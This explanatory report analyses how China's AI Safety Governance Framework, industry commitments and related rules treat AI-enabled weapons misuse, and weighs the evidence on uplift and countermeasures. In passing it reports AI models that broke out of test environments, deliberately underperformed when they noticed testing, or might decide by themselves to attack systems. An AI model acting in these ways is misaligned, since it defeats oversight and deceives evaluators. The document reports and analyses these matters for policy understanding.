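# How Chinese AI safety frameworks and standards treat the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction

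## Who writes these documents, and how binding are they?

Since 2024, Chinese state bodies and an industry alliance close to them have published a series of documents on AI safety. The documents list the risk that an AI system might help someone obtain a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, which also concerns governments and AI companies in the West. The best known of them is the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架, "the Framework"), a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. A national standards committee has issued it in three editions, in September 2024, September 2025 and September 2026. Another is the AI Safety Commitments ("the Commitments"), which 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024.

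Neither document is a law, but both carry some weight, partly because of the bodies that produced them and partly because Chinese regulators sometimes turn guidance into standards that companies cannot easily ignore.

### The regulator, the committee and the alliance

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees the internet, data and AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls it the country's most powerful regulator in those fields. CAC is both a state agency and a Communist Party office. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's plan for AI standards, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), lists CAC among the issuing bodies under its party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

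National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) publishes the Framework, rather than CAC under its own name. TC260 dates from April 2002, according to UNIDIR's *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee*, a database entry that uses the committee's older name. China has many such committees, each of which plans, drafts and reviews the national and sector standards for its field. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approves the committees. A national committee has at least 25 members, drawn from producers, users, consumers and public-interest bodies, according to Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, a guide for prospective members.

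TC260 formally answers to the Standardization Administration, and the cover of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has "of SAC" after the committee's name. Its working relationship, however, is with CAC. Wang Jingtao, who chaired TC260 in April 2025, was also a deputy director of CAC, according to *TC260 Organized its First Standards Week of 2025 in Suzhou, Jiangsu Province* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The official notices for the 2025 and 2026 editions of the framework describe both as produced "under the guidance" of CAC. Sheehan and Singer list TC260 as an organisation under CAC, which differs from the organisation chart but is probably a better guide to who decides.

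The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, convened the experts who drafted the 2025 edition of the Framework. For the 2026 edition, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, CAC's own data and technology centre, research institutes and companies, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Twenty-six bodies took part, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary in the Korean online newspaper OhmyNews. The 2025 edition's acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, so some of the firms that the Framework addresses helped to write it. Their involvement should make its advice practicable, but it also makes it unlikely that the text contains much that the largest developers would have fought.

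The Commitments come from another part of the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported at the time. Their formal host is the AI Industry Alliance, which overlaps closely with CAICT. Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the Alliance, and CAICT is the Alliance's secretariat, according to an account on the Chinese security news site Secrss. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Alliance as "a part of CAICT". These accounts don't mention CAC, so a company that breaks a Commitment would seem to answer to CAICT, if it answers to anyone.

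### From law down to pledge

Chinese instruments are ranked, and the consequences of ignoring one shrink as its rank falls. Laws come from the National People's Congress or its standing committee, administrative regulations from the State Council (the cabinet), and departmental rules from ministries and agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). All three are binding, and each also draws on the instruments above it. CAC's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) (the "2023 generative AI rules") begin by citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes as their basis. CAC issued these rules with six other bodies as its Decree No. 15, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude companies and institutes that develop models without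 offering them to that public.

A provider that ignores a departmental rule risks losing access to the market. Under the 2023 rules, services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator, a procedure called filing (备案). The consultancy Concordia AI judged in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that filing "resembles a licensing regime", and counted 302 registered systems at the end of 2024. By the end of October 2026, the national register held 1,245 services, and local authorities had registered another 955 applications that run on models already filed, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

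When a provider breaches the rules, regulators can warn it, order it to correct the fault and suspend the service. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that in one national campaign the authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and took action against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content harmful to minors, and did not include weapons knowledge.

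Standards rank below the rules. China's Standardization Law divides national standards into mandatory ones, with the prefix GB, and recommended ones, with the prefix GB/T. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. The state encourages firms to use recommended standards, but firms can ignore them without penalty unless something else, usually a contract or a regulator's procedure, requires compliance.

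The labelling of AI-generated content has both a rule and a standard behind it. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content* (2025) oblige services to attach labels, and a GB standard that took effect on the same day, 1 September 2025, fixes how the labels must look. (Strictly, CAC and three other agencies issued those Measures by notice and not by decree, which places them slightly below a departmental rule.)

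TC260 also publishes technical documents that are not national standards, and ignoring them brings no penalty in itself. A recent example is TC260-005, a set of ethics guidelines dated 19 May 2026. The introduction to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) describes the guidelines as a "principle-based reference" for companies, regulators, testing bodies and industry associations.

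These documents can still matter in practice. In February 2024 TC260 published another of them, TC260-003, on the basic security of generative AI services. It has no legal force of its own, but providers that apply for a filing have to assess themselves against it. TC260 later reworked it into a recommended national standard.

The voluntary pledge is the least binding of these documents. A summary in AGORA, an American database of AI policy documents, classes the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) as industry self-regulation. A signatory that breaks its promise risks embarrassment and perhaps questions from CAICT, which said in July 2025 that it would follow up an expanded version of the pledge through disclosure and testing.

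### The Framework's place on the ladder

CAC called the 2025 edition of the Framework "a technical document" of TC260 in a notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. That ranks it with the ethics guidelines, below any GB or GB/T standard and just above a pledge. TC260 spoke of "technical guidance" when it released the first edition (China Daily, 2024), and a foreign ministry spokesman presented the third as a set of recommendations (PTI, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). The American law firm Haynes Boone also reads the Framework as non-binding in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*.

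A company can therefore disregard the Framework without breaking the law. But regulators can still use it to assess the companies they supervise, according to Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. In an interview for state television two days after the third edition came out, he said the Framework is not mandatory but serves as a yardstick (标尺) (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He also said that companies that follow it unprompted will earn more trust from users.

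Wen is a scholar who does not speak for CAC, and he cited no case of a regulator using the Framework this way. His view gets a little support from Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, which helped draft the third edition. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li described an assessment system that combines companies' own evaluations with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If regulators do make spot checks, they will need criteria, and the Framework is the obvious place to look for them.

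The Framework can also gain force by being turned into binding standards. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards institute NIST, which is also guidance, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. They point out that in January 2025, four months after the first edition, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on content labelling, were in force by that September. They also note that ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading AI risks, a subject that edition had introduced.

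The grading standard is good evidence that the Framework shapes later standards and rules, since the idea clearly passed from the Framework into the standards programme. Labelling is weaker evidence, because CAC had already regulated synthetic content before the Framework existed, and the opening article of the labelling Measures cites the Cybersecurity Law and three earlier sets of CAC rules as its basis, not the Framework. Geopolitechs offers a simpler account, in which CAC has been in no hurry to issue new hard law on AI since the 2023 rules and keeps its influence through TC260 and the yearly updates. On that reading, the Framework partly substitutes for binding rules, at least for now. Even if labelling and grading did move from the Framework into later standards and rules, the passages on weapons may not.

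### Misuse, uplift and the list of weapons

In English-language AI policy, "misuse" means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, which excludes accidents and cases where the system itself goes wrong. The Chinese vocabulary is finer. TC260's third edition distinguishes 误用 (roughly, mistaken use), 滥用 (abuse) and 恶用 (malicious use). 滥用 is the usual term for the use of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs, as in 鲁, 肖 and colleagues (2026), in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua University collection on the abuse of AI by non-state actors.

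How much harm misuse could do depends on "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with what they could do without it. A chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia article on anthrax provides almost no uplift, because the user could already read the article, but one that can work out why a novice's experiment keeps failing may provide a lot. Developers look for such abilities partly through "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output.

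Safeguards that pass red-teaming on a company's own servers may fail when the model runs elsewhere. An "open-weight" model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify (Chinese documents generally say "open source", 开源). TC260 notes in the third edition that users may remove, weaken or bypass such a model's safety mechanisms, and that no one can send a fix to every copy.

Chinese documents also list different weapons. Western companies and governments usually use the term CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), while Chinese documents list 核生化导 (nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons). The Chinese term leaves out radiological weapons, or "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material with an ordinary explosive, and includes missiles, which are a means of delivering a warhead.

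The two lists most likely come from different fields. CBRN comes from civil defence and emergency response, which deal with the kinds of contamination a rescue crew might meet, so it covers dirty bombs. The Chinese list follows export control, which is concerned with what a buyer could build from the parts. Around the turn of the century, China wrote separate export rules for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile goods, including the missile regulations of 2002. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also groups nuclear, chemical and biological weapons with "their means of delivery". This explanation is an inference from how the terms are used, but it fits closely.

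English-language analysts often translate the Chinese phrase as "CBRN", which leaves out the missiles in the original and adds dirty bombs. Sheehan and Singer do this in the same article in which they quote the phrase correctly.

### The documents in order

The table runs from the 2023 rules to the end of 2026. Its last entry is an 18-point plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, which is unrelated to weapons. Rai (2026) summarised the plan in early November in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*

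| Date | Document | Issued by | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (in force 15 August 2023) | Generative AI rules | CAC and six other bodies | Binding departmental rule |
| February 2024 | TC260-003, basic security of generative AI services | TC260 | Technical document, used in filing |
| 9 September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Non-binding guidance |
| December 2024 | The Commitments | AI Industry Alliance, through CAICT | Voluntary pledge |
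| January 2025 | AI Safety Standards System 1.0 | TC260 | Draft plan for standards |
| March 2025 (in force 1 September 2025) | Labelling Measures | CAC and three other bodies | Binding |
| 26 July 2025 | China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework | CAICT with other institutes | Voluntary pledge |
| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 | Non-binding technical document |
| 19 May 2026 | TC260-005, ethics guidelines | TC260 | Non-binding technical document |
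| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Non-binding guidance |
| Reported 2 November 2026 | Plan on AI and employment | General Office of the State Council | Policy guidelines |

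## How do the three editions of the Framework describe the weapons risk?

TC260 has warned about weapons since the first edition of the Framework in September 2024, but that edition covered them in only half a sentence. The second edition explained how AI might spread weapons knowledge and who might exploit it. Neither the official notice of the third edition nor state television's report on that edition's priorities mentions weapons. The third edition does add two passages on severe harm, a line on catastrophic risks and a section on cyberattack.

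### 2024: help for non-experts

The weapons passage in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is section 3.2.2(c), "Risks of misuse of dual-use items and technologies". It is one of the "real-world risks", which also include failures in sectors such as finance and energy (item a) and ordinary crime (item b).

"Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, such as certain chemicals and machine tools. Its use in the heading supports the view that the Chinese list of weapons, which includes missiles, comes from that field. Export-control officials mostly worry about buyers getting hold of controlled items, whereas TC260's concern in this passage is that AI could make up for a person's lack of skill.

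TC260 says AI can seriously endanger national security, economic security and public health by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" these weapons. The second half of the quoted sentence is about cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software flaws.

This is a strong claim about uplift, since the four verbs cover the whole process from idea to attack. TC260 gives no example, study or mechanism to support it.

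The word "can" leaves some doubt about whether TC260 meant the AI systems of 2024 or later ones. The same edition is more explicit about timing in Section 3.2.4(c), on AI that seizes power from humans, which is headed "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The weapons item does not mention the future, which weakly suggests that TC260 saw weapons misuse as the nearer danger.

The person in the weapons item is a "non-expert" with no stated motive, and the phrase "improper use or abuse" is broad enough to include someone careless. The item does not mention terrorists. TC260 lists terrorism one item earlier, with violence, gambling and drugs, as a kind of crime in which AI might teach techniques or help to make tools.

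Two countermeasures in the first edition refer to the same weapons. One of them, section 4.1.2(c), advises developers not to train models on sensitive data about these weapons. So TC260 already believed in 2024 that a model could learn about them during training, although it did not explain this in the risk passage.

### 2025: knowledge out of control

The edition published a year later explains the risk in a new passage, which China Daily (2025) quoted and summarised. The passage describes a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

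In the weapons passage, "loss of control" means losing control of knowledge. Governments have kept some technical knowledge within a fairly small circle of institutions and people, and TC260 fears that AI will spread it more widely. The phrase is easy to misread because most English writing on AI safety uses it to mean that an AI system escapes human direction. TC260 also uses it that way when it writes about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

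The Framework's argument starts with training data, which developers draw from very broad collections of text. These may include what China Daily translates as "foundational knowledge" about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, even if they contain no secret weapon designs. Much of the basic science behind these weapons is ordinary chemistry, physics and biology, so a developer would struggle to remove all of it without making the model less useful.

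TC260 then points out that some systems use retrieval-augmented generation. These systems search a collection of documents, or the web, for passages related to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both the question and the passages. The model can therefore use material that was never in its training data, including material the developer filtered out.

Retrieval probably matters less than this suggests. A search tool can only find documents already within its reach, and a determined person could often find the public ones without AI. The model adds help with selecting, combining and explaining them, which could still be valuable to a beginner.

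The next step is for a user to extract the knowledge from the model. In section 2.1.3(e) of the third edition, TC260 describes how this can happen with other sensitive information. Knowledge from the training data stays hidden in the model's parameters, and a user may draw it out if the safeguards are weak or the model has not "forgotten" it. The section is about leaks of data and personal information and does not mention weapons, but the mechanism is much the same.

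The 2025 weapons passage describes "extremists or terrorists" who might first acquire know-how and then "even" design, manufacture, synthesise and use a weapon. The added "even" usefully separates learning about a weapon from having one, a distinction the first edition did not make.

Finally, TC260 warns of "undermining existing control regimes" and of greater risks to peace and security in every region. Export licensing and the weapons treaties restrict who can get materials, equipment and technical help. A specialist who advises a foreign weapons programme may need a licence or may be breaking the law, but a chatbot can give similar advice to anyone, in private and many times over.

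This last step is the weakest. A government that loses control of knowledge still controls materials and equipment, and the text that China Daily published does not distinguish between the two. David Heslop, a public health researcher at the University of New South Wales, raises the same worry in *AI让生物武器更易研发* (2026), the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's summary of an Australian broadcast report. He treats AI companies' safeguards as only a first line of defence and wants governments to tighten controls on laboratory materials and equipment. If knowledge does spread, governments will have to rely more on those physical controls.

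| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025), as China Daily reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the risk | Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | Loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities |
| Who misuses AI | "Non-experts" | "Extremists or terrorists" |
| How AI helps them | It lowers the level of ability they need | It supplies knowledge from training data and retrieved documents |
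| What they could do | Design, synthesise, acquire and use weapons | Acquire know-how, and "even" design, manufacture, synthesise and use weapons |
| What suffers | National, economic and public health security | Control regimes, and peace and security in all regions |

Translation may explain small differences in the verbs, but the change of culprit and the added mechanism are too large for that. The harm described is also now to the world's security rather than one country's. In the second edition, TC260 warns of what could happen if nobody governs these capabilities effectively, a condition that the first edition lacks.

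The first edition of the Framework already included the weapons risk, and the second edition expanded the explanation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second edition as "a significant evolution in risks covered" and gave CBRN misuse as one of its examples, which could be misread to mean that the weapons risk was new in 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that TC260 added detail to every section of the document, so some of the growth in the weapons passage reflects a general expansion.

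Chinese scholars have since written about the danger in similar terms. In the Tsinghua collection of March 2026, 鲁 and colleagues observe that frontier AI is changing how people obtain technical skills and expert knowledge, and fear that terrorist organisations and international criminal gangs will benefit. One of the six essays, by Sun Chenghao, is entirely about terrorists' use of highly capable language models. The collection followed discussions in Munich that February with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, so the scholars were also raising the subject with foreigners.

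### 2026: catastrophic risks and cyberattack

Commentary on the third edition has mostly been about matters other than the weapons risk. Xinhua's notice mentions an updated classification of risks but does not list them. CCTV News's report on the edition's priorities covered testing, the division of responsibilities and international cooperation. When CCTV News asked the law scholar Wen Yuheng what most distinguished the edition from its predecessors, he pointed to agents, which since late 2025 have moved AI from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

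OhmyNews discussed the document in more detail and claimed that it includes all the catastrophic risks that worry American legislators. But it quotes no passage on weapons, and its examples of what those legislators are discussing are audits of developers, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. Short commentaries omit most of a long document, so these do not show whether TC260 kept, changed or removed the 2025 wording. This section can therefore compare the weapons passages of only the first two editions.

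In section 1, among the general principles, TC260 undertakes to "actively study" consensus-based norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI (积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则). The first edition had no such line. Section 1.1 also calls for timely action against risks to human survival and development. The equivalent paragraph in 2024 covered only risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals.

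The new line does not necessarily cover weapons, because TC260 does not define "catastrophic" there. Western governments and AI companies usually count CBRN misuse among catastrophic risks, but the furthest-reaching danger TC260 describes in the preface is that models may come to improve themselves at a speed and in a direction that people can neither foresee nor control. The new line is also only an undertaking to study norms, not a set of norms.

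On cyberattack the third edition is much more concrete. In 2024 TC260 had dealt with it in one item under cyberspace risks and in the half-sentence on cyber weapons that follows the nuclear, biological and chemical ones. Now it has a section of its own, 2.2.3, with three items:

- AI greatly lowers the technical threshold for an attack, because a person can order a complex one in everyday language.
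- Defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt.
- An agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack a system by itself and then do so.

The first item has the same form as the 2024 weapons claim, but it is about hackers instead of weapon-makers. The third item has no counterpart in the two earlier weapons passages, where the risk depends on a person who intends harm or is at least careless. In a box in the same section, TC260 cites research and tests in which advanced models completed simulated multi-step attacks and broke out of their test environments. TC260 cited no such cases for weapons in 2024.

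### What the passages leave out

In the 2024 passage, and in the text of the 2025 passage in China Daily, TC260 doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to use AI to obtain a weapon or when that might become feasible. Both passages state the danger and roughly how it might arise, but a reader can't tell whether TC260 considers it likely or remote.

The Framework also doesn't set a level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. The same warning covers a model that summarises a textbook and one that can correct a failed experiment. TC260 began to grade AI risks in 2025, but that scheme covers AI risks in general. It would also be hard to measure whether a model had reached such a level. The third edition cites industry reports of models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse.

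Both passages also treat very different weapons as one risk. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which states guard closely and a chatbot can't supply, and a missile requires an industrial base. For a biological weapon, skill is probably a larger share of the difficulty, so help from AI could matter more. An article in TIME similarly criticizes Western AI companies for concentrating on a single "lone wolf" who releases a virus. It points out that chemical weapons, explosives and agents that don't spread from person to person involve different technical steps, so testing for pandemic viruses doesn't cover them. The Framework considers more than viruses, but a developer would not learn from these passages which weapon to test for first.

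The passages don't mention states either. TC260 wrote of non-experts in 2024 and of extremists and terrorists in 2025. In ZDFheute's *Biowaffen-Gefahr durch KI?*, the biologist Harald König of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, who has advised the German parliament on the subject, describes three scenarios. He thinks the most likely at present is that states, or people with expertise and laboratory experience, use AI to make existing viruses or toxins more dangerous or to develop new variants. In another, AI gives people without much background easier access to dangerous knowledge. In the third, AI is combined with automated laboratories that design, make and test biological substances largely by themselves. The 2024 passage covers only the scenario with unskilled people. The 2025 passage is a little broader, since a terrorist may also be a trained scientist.

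Another gap concerns specialised biological tools. Scientists use AI models built for biology, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Lianhe Zaobao reports that researchers have also used generative AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, in the hope of treating infections. The 2024 passage refers to AI in general and does not single out such tools. The 2025 passage reportedly describes a model that has absorbed existing weapons knowledge and passes it on. That description fits biological design tools badly, because they might help an expert produce something that no document describes. Keeping weapons texts out of the training data would do little to prevent that.

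### Does AI lower the barrier?

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the most direct test so far, for biology, of the 2024 claim that AI greatly helps non-experts. In their randomised trial, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks in biology, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without it.

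On that measure, AI gave no visible uplift. More than nine in ten people in each group failed, which suggests that something other than information held them back, most likely a lack of practical skill. The result also counts somewhat against TC260's September 2024 statement about "greatly reducing" what a non-expert needs, because the models in the trial were newer than any TC260 could have had in mind at the time.

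The trial has serious limits, though. If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages correspond to roughly four successes with AI and five without, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Such small numbers can rule out a dramatic effect but not a moderate one. The trial also provides little evidence about trained people, groups that work on one goal for years, or nuclear, chemical and missile weapons.

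The trial's models are also out of date. TC260's preface to the third edition describes a year of breakthroughs in long-range planning, long-context memory and complex reasoning, all of which might help someone carry out a long experiment. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026, so the result is good evidence about novices using mid-2025 AI but much weaker evidence about novices today.

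Other evidence suggests that instructions alone may not be enough to make a weapon. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* cites an April 2026 New York Times report that chatbots gave step-by-step information on obtaining biological materials and turning them into weapons. The company behind one of the chatbots later added safeguards. The article also cites a 2025 report by RAND, an American policy research organisation, which found that turning such information into a working weapon would still take specialised expertise and laboratory work. A chatbot's answer may also contain errors that only an expert would notice, so an alarming transcript is poor evidence that a novice could act on it.

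Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher at Southern Cross University in Australia, argues in Lianhe Zaobao that laboratories have been able to make dangerous biological material for decades. The need for expertise limited the risk, he says, but AI is now reducing that need. He also distinguishes having the instructions from being able to carry them out. According to the newspaper, the work still takes some professional skill, along with equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars.

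That sum would stop a casual troublemaker but not a well-funded group. Skill is the larger obstacle for such a group, but it can recruit skilled people. This is one reason to take König's ranking seriously, and there is now some evidence from actual use. In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic described five cases in which people used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. All of the users were working scientists, according to World Journal's *Anthropic：曾阻止科學家用AI模型製造生物武器*. Anthropic banned their accounts but said it could not conclude that they meant harm or confirm that their work would have led to a weapon.

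Five cases are too few to show who is most dangerous. Anthropic may also notice advanced work more readily than a beginner's clumsy questions. Intent is hard to judge from outside because malicious research often uses much the same analytical methods as legitimate research, as the computational biologist David Kainer points out in Lianhe Zaobao. Still, the cases fit the view that AI is currently more useful to people who already have expertise.

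The 2025 wording fits this evidence better than the 2024 wording. In 2025, TC260 put know-how first and added the weapon itself only as a further possibility, and the case for AI's influence is strongest for access to know-how. The support is thin for the other abilities in the 2024 list. The trial, which bears on making things in a laboratory, found no benefit from AI, and nobody has shown in practice that AI helps novices acquire or use such weapons.

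The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks. The Straits Times reports an attack on nine Mexican government agencies in which the attacker gave tasks to AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI and left them to work out the intermediate steps. The attack exposed about 400 million records. An attack on software needs no laboratory, so a model that knows how to carry one out can often do it. Biological attacks could become more like this if automated laboratories become common, and experts quoted by Lianhe Zaobao expect such laboratories to lower the practical barrier further.

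## What does the Framework ask developers to do, and how does it grade risk?

Only two of the countermeasures in the Framework's first edition mention weapons. In section 4.1.2(c), TC260 asks developers to exclude "sensitive data" about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from training. In section 4.2.2(b), it asks for better tracing of what people use AI systems for, to prevent them from making such weapons. The other measures that could help, such as testing, monitoring and emergency response, apply to AI risks in general.

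A table at the end of that edition matches each risk to its countermeasures. For the misuse of dual-use items, which includes the weapons risk, TC260 lists tracing end use and limiting services. It doesn't list excluding weapons data there, but under improper training content and data leaks. This may only be how TC260 chose to sort the measures, or it may reflect the 2024 risk passage, which didn't mention training data.

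### Who has to do what

TC260 addresses its technical measures to developers, service providers and users together, and most items don't specify which group should act. The guidelines later in the document separate developers from providers but don't mention weapons. The table's second column is therefore partly inference. The last column is entirely inference because TC260 doesn't give a method for checking each measure.

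| Measure in the 2024 edition | Who would act | Stage | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude sensitive weapons data, 4.1.2(c) | Developer | Before and during training | Inspect the data or the filter; otherwise only indirectly, by testing the model |
| Limit services by use and cut features open to abuse, 4.2.2(a) | Provider | Design and launch | Try to use the service outside its stated scope |
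| Trace end use, 4.2.2(b) | Provider, perhaps with business customers | Operation | Inspect account records and logs |
| Test regularly and write detailed reports, 6.1(g) to (j) | Developer | Development and after | Read the reports, if the developer shares them |
| Monitor risks in real time, 6.2(f) | Provider | Operation | Inspect monitoring records |
| Report safety incidents to the authorities, 6.2(h) | Provider | After an incident | Compare reports with incidents known from elsewhere |
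| Prepare emergency plans and hold drills, 5.7 | Authorities, with developers and providers | Before an incident | Ask for the plan or watch a drill |

The testing guidelines are fairly detailed about method. They say developers should define the aims and scope of a test, build varied test data, and use both manual and automated testing, including in simulated environments. Developers can choose what to test for, so they could follow all of this advice without asking a model about nerve agents. The guidelines also do not tell developers to publish their test reports or send them to a regulator.

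TC260 has revised the measures twice since then. SESEC reported that the 2025 edition replaced the separate guidelines for developers, providers and users with guidelines for each stage of a system's life. The third edition lists four stages: developing models, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. It also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents and a section on regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where companies can try out new technology with some room for error.

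According to OhmyNews, the agent appendix calls for each agent to have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and for a human to approve high-risk operations. Human approval would help if an agent placed a dangerous order by mistake, but not if the person approving the order wanted the weapon.

Neither SESEC's summary of the second edition nor Xinhua's official notice of the third mentions TC260 adding or dropping a weapons measure. The notice says only that TC260 "optimised and adjusted" (优化调整) its technical and governance measures. The 2024 wording is therefore the most reliable guide to what TC260 wants done about weapons, although the later wording may differ.

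### Filtering the training data

In the first edition, TC260 tells developers to exclude sensitive weapons data but doesn't define "sensitive". If the word covers only closely held information, such as warhead designs, a developer working from public text will find little to remove. On a broader reading, it could cover much of ordinary science. Nerve agents are chemically related to some pesticides, and a paper on how a virus infects cells may help someone develop either a vaccine or a weapon.

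The simplest filter removes every document that contains a word from a list. It will remove histories of arms control and safety sheets for farm chemicals, but miss a document that describes a laboratory method without mentioning the weapon. Developers can instead train a classifier, a smaller model that uses the whole text to estimate how likely a document is to be dangerous. A classifier makes fewer mistakes, but the developer must still choose how high that likelihood has to be before the filter removes a document.

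Even a good classifier will remove far more harmless documents than dangerous ones, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, and 10,000 of them contain sensitive weapons material. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags one ordinary document in a thousand will remove 9,500 sensitive documents, miss 500, and remove about a million harmless ones. A million out of a billion is a small loss overall, but the mistakes will cluster in fields such as toxicology and virology, where a model for scientists needs the material most.

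Moonshot, a developer in Beijing, has published figures on the effect of filtering training data, though for hacking rather than weapons. It removed cyber-related data from the text used to train its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and from the tasks the model later learned from by trial and error, while preserving general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures.

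Filtering reduced the score by about a tenth, but the filtered model still did better than its predecessor. No outsider has verified the figures. If they are right, general programming ability probably made up for much of the missing data. Filtering might do more against biological weapons, where success depends on practical details that a model can't easily work out from general principles. But a model that understands chemistry well may be able to reconstruct some of what a filter removed.

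Filtering also affects only what the model learned during its original training. A search tool can retrieve the removed documents when a user asks a question, as TC260 recognised in 2025. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train it further on any documents they have.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has filtered its training data. A model that refuses a question about anthrax may lack useful information, or it may have the answer and have been trained to withhold it. To find out which, a tester has to get past the refusal, which is easier for the developer than for anyone else.

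### Limiting and tracing use

TC260's measures for finished products work best when the product has a narrow purpose. Under section 4.2.2(a), providers should limit a service according to how people actually use it, and the system should not go beyond its "preset scope". A bank's chatbot can refuse all chemistry questions because few customers need it to answer them. A general assistant has no comparable scope. People use it for chemistry homework, among other things, so its provider has to separate harmless questions from dangerous ones within the same subject.

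The 2024 edition of TC260's Framework does not directly tell providers to block answers that would help someone make a weapon. Its measures on outputs cover personal information, discrimination, false or inaccurate content, and interference that makes a model unreliable. They also cover "important data", a category in Chinese data law for information whose leak could harm national security or the public interest. Some weapons information would presumably count as important data, but an ordinary explanation of how to culture a bacterium would not.

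Tracing end use is another idea from export control. A company that sells a machine tool abroad may have to find out who will use it and for what, and the authorities can sometimes inspect the buyer's factory. The provider of a hosted AI service can do something similar because it runs the model on its own computers and can keep records of accounts and questions. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that this is partly why the cases of possible biological weapons work that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 came to light.

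Even so, a provider sees only questions and answers, not the laboratory, and has to guess at the user's purpose. Someone who wants to hide a project can divide it among several accounts or providers so that each part looks harmless. Many people also use a model through another company's app, so the developer may know which app is sending the questions but not who is asking them.

Developers lose even this limited view once someone downloads a model, because it runs on the user's own hardware and doesn't have to send anything back. A developer could make people register before downloading, but the register would record only who took the first copy, not who received the files later or what anyone did with them. Licence terms can forbid weapons work, but the developer would have no way of noticing a breach. In section 5.2, TC260 also asks for labels on AI-generated content. These may help to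 show where a piece of text came from, but a weapon made with a model's help would not carry one.

The other measures for this stage are also weaker for models that people can download. TC260 advises providers to reserve a contractual right to end a service when they detect misuse, and to report incidents promptly. It tells developers to make sure that a commercial version can go back to an earlier one. These measures work on a hosted service, where the operator can quickly withdraw a faulty model. If the model has been downloaded, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it, so anyone who wants to exploit the fault can keep the old one.

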